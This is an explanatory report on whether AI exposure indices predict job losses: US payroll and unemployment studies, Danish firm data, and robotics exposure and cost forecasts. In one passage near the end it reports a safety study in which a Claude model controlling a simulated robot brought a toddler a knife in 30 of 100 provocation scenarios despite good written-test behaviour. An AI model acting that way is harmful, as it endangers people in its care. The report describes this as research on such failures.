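Usage data also inevitably lag behind what AI can do. Massenkoff and McCrory's records end in November 2025, when the best AI system could complete only a few percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A year later, the best model could complete 41%. A designer whose work AI could not do in 2025 would have had low observed exposure just before the technology improved most. For someone choosing a three-year training course, a capability forecast with large errors may be more useful than an accurate record of last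 year's use.

Actual use is the better guide to how AI has already affected employment. Ideally, the data would come from a survey of all workers, with company records adding detail about tasks. Researchers looking for early warnings need separate figures for capability, cost, legal limits and use, because low use can have different causes. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory found no use of Claude for authorising drug refills or for pruning trees. A change in the rules or in a pharmacy's software could quickly expose refill authorisation to AI, but AI can't prune trees without a robot.

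## 2022 to 2026: did exposed occupations lose jobs?

Most tests of whether AI has cost people their jobs use an exposure index to sort occupations into more and less exposed groups. They then compare how employment in each group changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

Suppose employment of young people in exposed jobs, such as programmer, falls by 6%, while employment of young people in less exposed jobs, such as nursing aide, rises by 10%. The estimated effect is the difference, −16 percentage points. Subtracting removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

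### Why the comparison can mislead

That assumption is doubtful for 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list several other shocks that hit exposed occupations at about the same time. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in four decades. Job advertisements for software developers peaked early that year and then fell sharply, as technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A tax change also made American firms deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. If such shocks cut exposed employment by 5% and other employment by 1%, the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference of four percentage points to AI.

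Cline and Kaymak (2025), in *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?*, found that the rate at which young graduates find jobs had been declining since about 2000. Graduates tend to work in exposed occupations, so in a study that starts in 2022, part of this decline can look like an effect of AI.

An old index causes the opposite error, making the estimated job loss too small. Suppose AI cuts employment by 10% in the occupations that raters marked as exposed in 2023. Suppose also that by 2026 AI can do much of the work in half of the comparison group, and employment in that half falls by 4%. Employment in the whole comparison group is then down 2%, so the estimated effect is −8 percentage points instead of −10.

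AI can also displace someone whose occupation is barely exposed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, and the firm fills the freed time with work the other two did. As a result, one of the less skilled workers loses their job while the exposed worker keeps theirs.

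### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, on millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in these occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

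To account for shocks to particular companies, they added a control for each firm in each month, which in effect compares young people in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm at the same time. If a bank freezes all hiring because interest rates have risen, the freeze affects both groups and cancels out of the comparison. With this control, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed fifth. The body of the paper gives the result as 15 log points, which is closer to 14%. The differences for older age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

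The control doesn't remove shocks that affect some jobs in a firm more than others. For example, a software company that hired too many programmers in 2021 may stop hiring them but keep hiring sales staff, and the comparison would then count the drop in programmer hiring as an effect of AI.

Another of their results ties the decline more closely to AI. They used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly automates work from those where it mostly assists. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew in occupations where AI use was most assistive. It isn't obvious why higher interest rates would produce that pattern.

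The gap has grown in the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which extends the data to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. This gap is relative, so if employment in the less exposed occupations had risen by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%, not 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly responded. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

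The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, control for remote work and interest-rate sensitivity, or use other exposure measures. But their revision is more cautious than the 2025 version, in which they reported that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models were widely used. They now report that some of the divergence predates generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say they found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

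Controlling for education also shrinks the gap, but this result is hard to interpret. If the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, the control correctly removes that part of the gap, but if AI weakened it, the control removes some of AI's effect.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues tested the timing directly by measuring the risk that someone in a given occupation and state is receiving unemployment benefits, the same measure Frank used in the 2023 study of unemployment claims. Their data run from January 2015 to October 2025, and they use the 2023 exposure scores.

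Computer specialists and other exposed workers normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than, for example, construction workers. That gap shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. Risk in the most exposed occupations started rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off in the quarters after it. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern with several other exposure indices, including one based on recorded use of Claude.

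They then added interest rates to the analysis. Without them, exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed the effect of interest rates to differ for exposed occupations, the additional effect of exposure after the release was no longer significant and explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

This is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effects. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because the ten years contain only one large rise in rates, which overlaps with the spread of chatbots. Early 2022 was also the low point after the pandemic, so some of the later increase was probably a return to normal. Frank and colleagues say their method identifies timing, not causes.

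People looking for their first job often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they calculated:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed first jobs − share of all first jobs) / share of all first jobs

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all first jobs that began in a given month but only 9% of the most exposed ones, its gap would be −10. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020. Their shortfall also opened before ChatGPT's release. They were similarly underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was poor for graduates in general.

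The study's recent graduates are hard to compare with earlier ones because the data covered older classes for up to three years after graduation and the newest classes for less. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, a reversal of the earlier pattern. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within a year of graduation, the reversal disappeared for the class of 2023.

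The pay data are more consistent with displacement. Before December 2022, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed earned more, and afterwards that premium was about 70% smaller. However, the salaries are a company's estimates, not actual pay. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the exposed skills also had shorter job searches after the release, which would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless.

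Frank and colleagues think their results conflict less with the payroll study than they appear to, because the payroll gap has widened over time, with no sudden drop in November 2022. That seems right for the first year or two, when much of the deterioration was probably not due to AI. The later widening is harder to explain without AI. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, yet the payroll gap kept growing until at least June 2026, eight months after Frank and colleagues' data end.

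Researchers also disagree about whether AI is mainly replacing beginners. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen faster.

### National surveys, with five indices

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, applied five exposure measures to the same questions. They used the Felten index, Webb's patent score, Eisfeldt and colleagues' score, and two versions of the 2023 scores, one rated by people and one by GPT-4.

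Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI on the Felten index, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force more often or moving to less exposed occupations, and industries that employed many of them were still growing. Unemployment rose slightly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their jobs were exposed.

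The other measures gave similar results, with two small exceptions, both based on ratings produced by language models. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the unemployment rate rose more from 2022–23 to 2024–25 among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 percentage points on the GPT-4 scores and about 0.3 on Eisfeldt and colleagues' scores. An extra 0.3 points is three more unemployed people for every thousand in the labour force.

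These results rule out mass unemployment among exposed workers by early 2025, but not a smaller effect. The least exposed fifth includes many construction workers. If high interest rates raised unemployment among them, the comparison could hide harm from AI to exposed workers. At the time, only about 9% of American businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly tracks the share of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure and checks whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* It also measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. In October 2025 the lab found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was widespread, according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the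 Labor Market* (2025). In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The decline in the payroll data could easily be too small to show up in national totals. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of all workers, and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations. That group would make up 1.6% of employment, so a 19% shortfall in its jobs would be 0.3% of all jobs, spread over more than three years.

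Any effect should be easier to detect in a study of young graduates alone. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's. They chose summer because graduates enter the job market then and their unemployment is highest. The rate did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

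Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, most of which came after ChatGPT's release. If AI has been reducing graduate hiring gradually since 2023, part of the effect is already in their baseline. Their result is good evidence against the sudden collapse in 2026 that several business leaders had predicted, but weaker evidence about a slow decline.

### Denmark: steady pay, smaller firms

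Danish researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of nearly everyone's job and pay, so they can study adoption itself. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Some employers encouraged chatbot use and others did not, so they could compare people in similar jobs.

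Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 1%. Users saved an average of 3% of their working time, far below the 50% saving on a task that the 2023 rubric requires. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 3% covers all of a person's work.

This design avoids the problem of interest rates, because they affect adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation about equally. But if AI lowered demand for all journalists, including those whose employers ignored chatbots, the comparison would show no effect. In their 2026 paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard find that AI had quickly changed how people did their jobs but had not affected their pay after two years.

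*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a September 2026 study from Denmark's central bank, is less reassuring. It used monthly wage records to measure how far employment had fallen below its earlier trend at firms that first used AI in 2023 and at other firms. After two years, the adopters had fallen 6% further behind their trend than the other firms had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%.

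The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying more off. AI-exposed occupations were 25% below trend, compared with 7% for other occupations. The slowdown was most visible among younger and more educated workers, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). This is some of the best support for exposure scores so far, because the more exposed occupations fell furthest below trend in a group of firms known to use AI.

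Small firms that adopt a new technology early may already have been growing unusually fast. Such firms often slow down, and would then fall below their own trend even if AI had no effect.

The two Danish results can both be true. Humlum and Vestergaard tracked workers, while Bonin and colleagues tracked firms' payrolls. If one firm doesn't hire a graduate, the graduate may find a similar job at another, so the first firm shrinks but the graduate's earnings don't fall. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, explained the lack of a clear effect on total Danish employment in much the same way. Bonin and colleagues' data also run about a year longer, and the gap they found nearly doubled in the later months.

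### The reports of autumn 2026

American unemployment was low in September 2026, at 4.2%, but employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). In November, several reports said that signs of AI-related job loss were growing, but their evidence varied widely in quality.

Some of the evidence that AI is hurting employment is thin. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, traces the claim to a Financial Times article about a social media post and a circulated bank note. In the post, the financial researcher Eric Basmajian said that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% a year since 2022. But productivity is output divided by labour, so it also rises when firms cut staff for other reasons. The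 bank note, apparently from Goldman Sachs, showed unemployment rising with AI exposure in professional industries outside technology. The evidence covers only the United States.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

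The fall is real, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before anyway, no jobs are missing. The report also found that in industries with widespread AI use, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, a period that includes the hiring boom after the pandemic. But the boom alone doesn't explain why the share barely changed across the broader economy. The researchers mention interest rates and pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

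The more careful evidence comes from the regional Federal Reserve banks. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland bank on 9 November, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

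In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, an August paper from the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job-finding rates fell more among unemployed people from highly exposed occupations. In a second August paper, *Aggregate or Structural?*, they estimated how much this contributed to the national decline. Job-finding rates fell most among exposed workers with previously stable careers, but that group is too small to drive the national figure, and less exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". Even that may overstate AI's effect, since exposed workers could be struggling for the other reasons that Frank and colleagues list.

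American firms are now hiring fewer people into exposed jobs, but there is no sign of mass layoffs. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring is due to AI.

### Sources of the disagreement

| Study | Data | How it identifies AI | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Exposure scores | Aged 22 to 25 | Employment 19% below that of less exposed peers |
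| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | US labour data to early 2025 | Five exposure scores | All ages | At most 0.3 points more unemployment |
| Yale Budget Lab, reported by EconoTimes | US labour data, analysed October 2026 | Measures of AI use | All ages | No link with employment or unemployment |
| Frank and colleagues | US benefit claims to October 2025 | 2023 scores | People claiming benefits | Risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off |
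| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey to August 2026 | Summer 2026 against earlier summers | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Kaymak | US job and unemployment flows since late 2022 | Exposure to AI's capabilities | All ages | More unemployment, through slower job finding |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and records, 2023 and 2024 | Chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations | All ages | No effect on earnings or hours |
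| Bonin and colleagues | Danish wage records to late 2025 | Firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Firms' staff | Employment 11% behind |

The choice of index explains surprisingly little of the disagreement among studies. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, Frank and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached different conclusions, but each team got roughly the same result from all of the several indices it tried. Recent indices agree well enough about which jobs are highly exposed that replacing one with another seldom reverses a result about employment.

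Wages may be an exception. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in more exposed occupations. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) instead measured exposure with records of Claude use. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in high-use occupations after 2023, but no effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, but few service occupations are likely to have high recorded use of Claude, so that figure probably rests on a small number of them. Yin and Ogut had already found that replacing one set of Claude records with another could reverse an estimated effect.

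Studies disagree about jobs mostly because they use different data and measure different outcomes. Payroll records count people in work, so they show a hiring freeze as soon as more people leave than are hired. Unemployment rates miss people who stop looking or settle for other work. Benefit claims miss most first-time jobseekers. A fall in hiring should therefore be easiest to see in payroll records and hardest to see in benefit claims, which is roughly what the studies found.

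ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers either, which could explain why the gap is smaller in national surveys. Massenkoff and McCrory still found slower hiring of young people into exposed jobs in the government's household survey. But Dominski and colleagues, using the same survey, found no significant change in total employment where exposure had risen more.

The period studied also matters. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose data end in early 2025, found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. Kaymak, using later data, found that it had risen more in exposed occupations. But Kaymak's starting point of late 2022 is close to the low point that Frank and colleagues identified, so some of that rise is probably the return to normal after the pandemic. Differences between states may help settle the question. Frank and colleagues found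 that the unemployment risk of computer workers did rise after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, now use unemployment claims to track AI-related job loss in California.

### Ranking, size and timing

The indices have ranked occupations fairly well for young workers, whose employment fell furthest behind in occupations that had scored high. The Danish firms also cut back most in the same kinds of job. The rankings have predicted poorly for experienced workers, who kept their jobs in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience. An index can't reflect that difference if it gives the same score to a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old programmer.

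The losses are much smaller than the exposure scores might lead one to expect. The shortfall is 19% for young workers in exposed occupations and close to zero for their older colleagues. Even if AI caused all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the loss would be 4.5% of the expected total. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed Danish industries to firms' adoption of AI.

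Eloundou and colleagues published the 2023 scores in March of that year, before most of the payroll gap had opened. The gap's growth since then is therefore close to a real forecast test, which is an advantage over the indices that researchers tested on data to 2020. But the same desk jobs had begun to weaken a year earlier, and a forecaster who extended that trend would also have ranked them near the bottom. None of the scores included a date for job losses or indicated that the first losses would be jobs that firms never advertised.

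## 2026: exposure scores for robots

Indices built for language models score physical work near zero mostly because of how they define exposure. Under the 2023 rubric, a task that needs hands gets an E0 no matter what robots can do. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) shows the size of the effect by multiplying two figures from Mertens and colleagues' worker evaluations: the share of a job family's tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and the share of the models' answers that workers accepted. The result is 52% for computer and mathematical jobs and 12% for construction and mining.

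Nearly all of that gap comes from the first figure, which varied fivefold between job families, while the acceptance rate varied only between 50% and 69%. Language models are therefore not much worse at a builder's paperwork than at an analyst's, but the builder has far less of it. Robots could still do the rest of the builder's work, and measuring that exposure requires a different index.

### The factory robots of the past

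Economists had already measured exposure to robots in two ways. Webb matched robot patents to job tasks, and others counted the robots that firms had installed. Sartor and colleagues object that both methods describe the robots of past decades, which repeat programmed movements in places arranged around them. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review published by Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Most industrial robots in use still follow a script or a human operator. Counting installed robots also misses jobs where robots are not yet used, so hotel cleaners would score zero until hotels bought some.

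Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) gives the best-known estimate from installation data. It measures each US local labour market's exposure by its mix of industries and how fast those industries were adopting robots, then compares changes in jobs and pay. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the total effect was about two fewer people in work for every thousand of working age. This national effect was small, but robots were concentrated in places with car plants, where the losses were much larger.

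In *Robots at Work*, however, Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment due to robots in 17 countries over the same years, although low-skilled workers' share of employment shrank.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the jobs lost per installed robot is useful because exposure scores can't show how many jobs a technology will eliminate. But to use the estimate, a forecaster would also have to predict how many robots firms will buy. A warehouse robot or a self-driving lorry may also displace fewer people than a welding arm did.

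### What today's robots can do

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, measures exposure to current robots. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars. It rates O*NET's physical tasks from E0 to E3. E0 means no current robot can do the task, and the other ratings depend on how structured a setting the robot needs. Some tasks are feasible only in a place built for robots, such as an assembly line. Others are feasible in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse, and a few in unpredictable surroundings, such as a street.

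Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. Robots can do 74% of this work, or 34% of all working time. The work they can do in unstructured settings makes up only about 1% of working time. About two thirds of the 34% is in spaces built for robots, according to *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's newsletter.

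| Kind of work | Share of all working time |
|---|---|
| Not physical | 54% |
| Robots can do it, but only in places built for them | 23% |
| Robots can do it in fairly orderly places | 10% |
| Robots can do it in unpredictable places | 1% |
| Physical, but no robot can do it | 12% |

The 74% is therefore a high estimate. Shelf-stacking would count as exposed even if robots could do it only in a shop designed around them, although most shelf-stackers work in ordinary shops.

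Rivière and Denain's review shows how much robots' abilities depend on the setting. In February 2026, warehouse robots could pick and place thousands of kinds of objects with more than 99% reliability. One of them, Amazon's Vulcan, works in an area without people and calls for help when it gets stuck. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case. The robot that came closest to assembling flat-pack furniture handled only one type of plank, and a person put in all the screws. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining.

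Driving and warehouse jobs score high on the Anthropic index. Nursing and general repair jobs score low, because robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled settings. Workers exposed to robots are more likely to be men and to have less education and lower pay, so they are mostly different people from those exposed to language models.

The exact percentages depend heavily on judgement. 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* ("Can robots work more cheaply than people?") that Anthropic used Claude to analyse jobs and estimate working time, capabilities and costs, sometimes inferring what robots can do from examples of similar work. Exposure scores for language models changed a great deal when researchers used a different model to produce them, and the 74% might change too.

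### Cheaper than people for 0.3% of work

Robots cost less than people for only 0.3% of working time, which is less than a hundredth of the work they can do. The comparison is between the yearly cost of a robot and the yearly cost of the labour it replaces:

cost ratio = yearly cost of the robot / (workers' worth of output × yearly cost of a worker)

A ratio below 1 means the robot is cheaper. According to 中村, the estimate of the robot's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision.

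Suppose a robot costs $250,000 to buy and install and lasts ten years, or $25,000 a year. Maintenance and electricity add $15,000 a year and supervision adds $20,000, for a total of $60,000. If the robot does 80% as much work as a person who costs $45,000 a year, the ratio of its cost to the cost of the same human work is 60,000 / (0.8 × 45,000) = 1.67. The robot would break even if its total annual cost fell by 40%, or if it worked two thirds faster at the same annual cost.

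Packing is one of the few occupations where robots are competitive, and they can do 97% of the work. Robots are not competitive in welding, even though factories have used welding robots for decades. A welder may also move large parts, climb ladders and check the quality of the finished work. According to 최, automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

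### The 50-year backtest

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs that were more exposed to robots than in others. The exposure ranking is therefore consistent with the direction of these changes, over a much longer period than the tests of most AI indices cover.

Robots may not have caused the declines. Exposed workers tend to have less education, so import competition, weaker unions and growing demand for graduates probably hurt them too. Robots are also unlikely to be the main cause given the estimate that they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of work. If that is true after decades of falling prices, firms had little reason to use robots in most exposed jobs earlier.

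However, the 0.3% counts only work that people still do. When robots took over spot welding in car factories, people stopped spending time on it, so it dropped out of the calculation. The figure may therefore greatly understate how much labour robots have replaced. A more convincing backtest would compare occupations where firms bought robots with equally exposed occupations where they didn't.

### Extending the trends

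Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. They can't yet do 26% of physical work, so if the trend continues, the share they can do after t years is:

share of physical work = 1 − 0.26 × 0.98^t

This gives 79% after ten years and 88% after forty. Growth is slow because the 2% applies only to the remaining work, so it adds about half a percentage point in the first year.

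The formula doesn't measure whether robots can do the same tasks in more settings, which may be the most important kind of progress. If robots learned to do in homes and on building sites what they now do only in specially designed places, the share would stay at 74%, even though they would be useful to many more employers. A better forecast would have a separate trend for each type of setting.

Costs are the larger obstacle. Robots would have to become about 70% cheaper to undercut people for 10% of US work. The time this takes depends on how fast costs fall:

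years = ln(1 − total fall needed) / ln(1 − yearly fall)

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. At that rate, a 70% drop would take ln(0.3) / ln(0.97), or about 40 years. At 10% a year, it would take under 12. The table also includes a smaller price cut that 최 reports.

| Total fall in cost | Work for which robots are cheaper | Years at 3% a year | Years at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
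| 20% | 0.8% | 7 | 2 |
| 70% | 10% | 40 | 11 |

The effect of price cuts is far from linear. The first 20% off the price adds half a percentage point, so prices could fall for several years with little visible effect before robots quickly became competitive for many tasks. Welding would take longer than most. A robot that costs five times as much as a person needs an 80% price cut, which takes 53 years at the slower rate.

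The 40-year estimate also depends on wages staying fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, the estimate would drop to about 30 years. According to Palihapitiya, costs in Anthropic's fastest scenario fall up to four times faster than in the past, and robots reach 10% of work around 2040. If costs fell by a steady 12% a year, robots would reach that level in about nine years, so the scenario presumably has the decline speeding up gradually.

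### Are past rates a fair guide?

People have repeatedly predicted that robots would spread faster than they did. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

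A better argument for expecting faster progress now is that a robot controlled by a general AI model can use what the model learned elsewhere, whereas engineers had to program a traditional factory robot for each task. Palihapitiya cites a test by the robot maker Figure in 30 homes that were new to its robot. Adding videos of people to the robot's training raised the share of tasks it fully finished from 9% to 56%. This is progress on transfer, which Rivière and Denain had identified in February as the bottleneck.

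A robot that finishes 56% of its tasks is still far from what most employers need. Even one that succeeded 95% of the time would make 50 mistakes in a shift of 1,000 parts, and the cost of using it would include paying someone to be there to fix them.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, with mixed results. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than the best models built specifically for robots. In other tests, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to produce the movements.

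Safety problems could also slow adoption. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do, but the robot controlled by Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a real home. They do suggest that a good score on a written test is a poor predictor of how a model will behave when it controls a robot.

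AI may cut the cost of robots sooner by making them easier to program. Sartor and colleagues note that deployment costs and integration time are major barriers compared with the price of the hardware. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed in the original experiment. The humans were not robotics experts, so the gap would be smaller against professional engineers.

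Programs written with AI can also control a robot reliably without further help from the model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test in which a two-armed robot used such programs to attempt eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded 92% of the time.

Faster robots would also lower costs, because Anthropic measures cost per unit of work. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, although they can work 20 hours a day. A robot working 20 hours at a quarter of a person's speed does about 63% as much in a day as a person working eight hours. Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid from Figure that sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. If that robot reached human speed at the same yearly cost, its cost per package would fall by 75%. For some tasks, better software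 alone could therefore cut costs by the required 70%.

The forty-year estimate is probably too long, because it is based on a period when AI did little to make robots faster or easier to program. But no one has yet shown that costs are falling by 10% a year across the many kinds of robot that firms would need. For planning, 2040 to the 2060s seems a reasonable range for when robots will become cheaper than people for a tenth of US work.

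### Sixteen capabilities and 52 abilities

In October 2026, Sartor and colleagues instead adapted Felten and colleagues' method, which links a technology to the abilities that jobs require. They first used a language model to extract 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. These include grasping, moving over ground, planning a path, sensing touch and working physically alongside people.

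Another language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It rated every pair 20 times, five times from the perspective of each of four professionals, such as a robotics engineer or an occupational therapist. The researchers averaged the ratings and divided by 4, so each pair has a score between 0 and 1. An ability's relatedness to robots, R, is the sum of its 16 scores. Spatial orientation has the highest R, at 11.75, and written expression the lowest, at 0.31.

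As in Felten and colleagues' 2021 index, an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities, in this case of R:

exposure = sum of (R × importance × level) / sum of (importance × level)

Importance is the rating of how much the ability matters in the job, divided by the maximum rating of 5. Level is the rating of how much of the ability the job demands, divided by the maximum rating of 7.

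Suppose a packer's job required only two abilities, manual dexterity (R = 7.00, weight 0.4) and oral expression (R = 1.54, weight 0.1). Its exposure would be (2.80 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 5.9. A telephone salesperson's job might have the opposite weights, which would lower the exposure to 2.6. The published scores are also standardised, so the average occupation gets 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

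Pile-driver operators are the most exposed of 774 occupations, followed by sewing machine operators. Lorry drivers and airline pilots are also in the top 20. University teachers fill most of the bottom 20, which also includes telemarketers. Exposure is lower in jobs that pay more (a correlation of −0.42), require more education (−0.71) or depend more on creative abilities (−0.85).

Sartor and colleagues call the index an upper bound because it leaves out whether current robots are good enough, what they cost, and whether safety rules allow them. The language model had to assume that robots already had each capability. For example, robots handle cloth badly because it bends and slips, but the dexterity that sewing machine operators need still counts fully toward their exposure score.

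The index is a standardised score, not a share of anything, so "upper bound" is a slightly confusing name for it. Construction's average of 1.12 means that the abilities used in construction are closely related to robotics compared with those used in other jobs. It isn't a limit on how much of the work robots could eventually do. The researchers advise readers to treat the index as a ranking. When they checked the language model's ratings against a survey of people, the order was similar but the levels were wrong.

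The index also isn't tied to what robots can do at a particular date. It assumes that they have all 16 capabilities, so it won't change when they acquire one. But it can show which capabilities affect the ranking most. Removing physical collaboration and assistance moves the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points, while removing touch sensing moves it by 0.4. Removing all four handling capabilities together has an effect about 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects, because when only one is missing, the similar ones that remain keep the ranking much the same.

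### Where the two rankings disagree

The two indices give similar results for transport but not for repair work. Sartor and colleagues publish averages for broad job families, so the comparison with Anthropic's examples is approximate.

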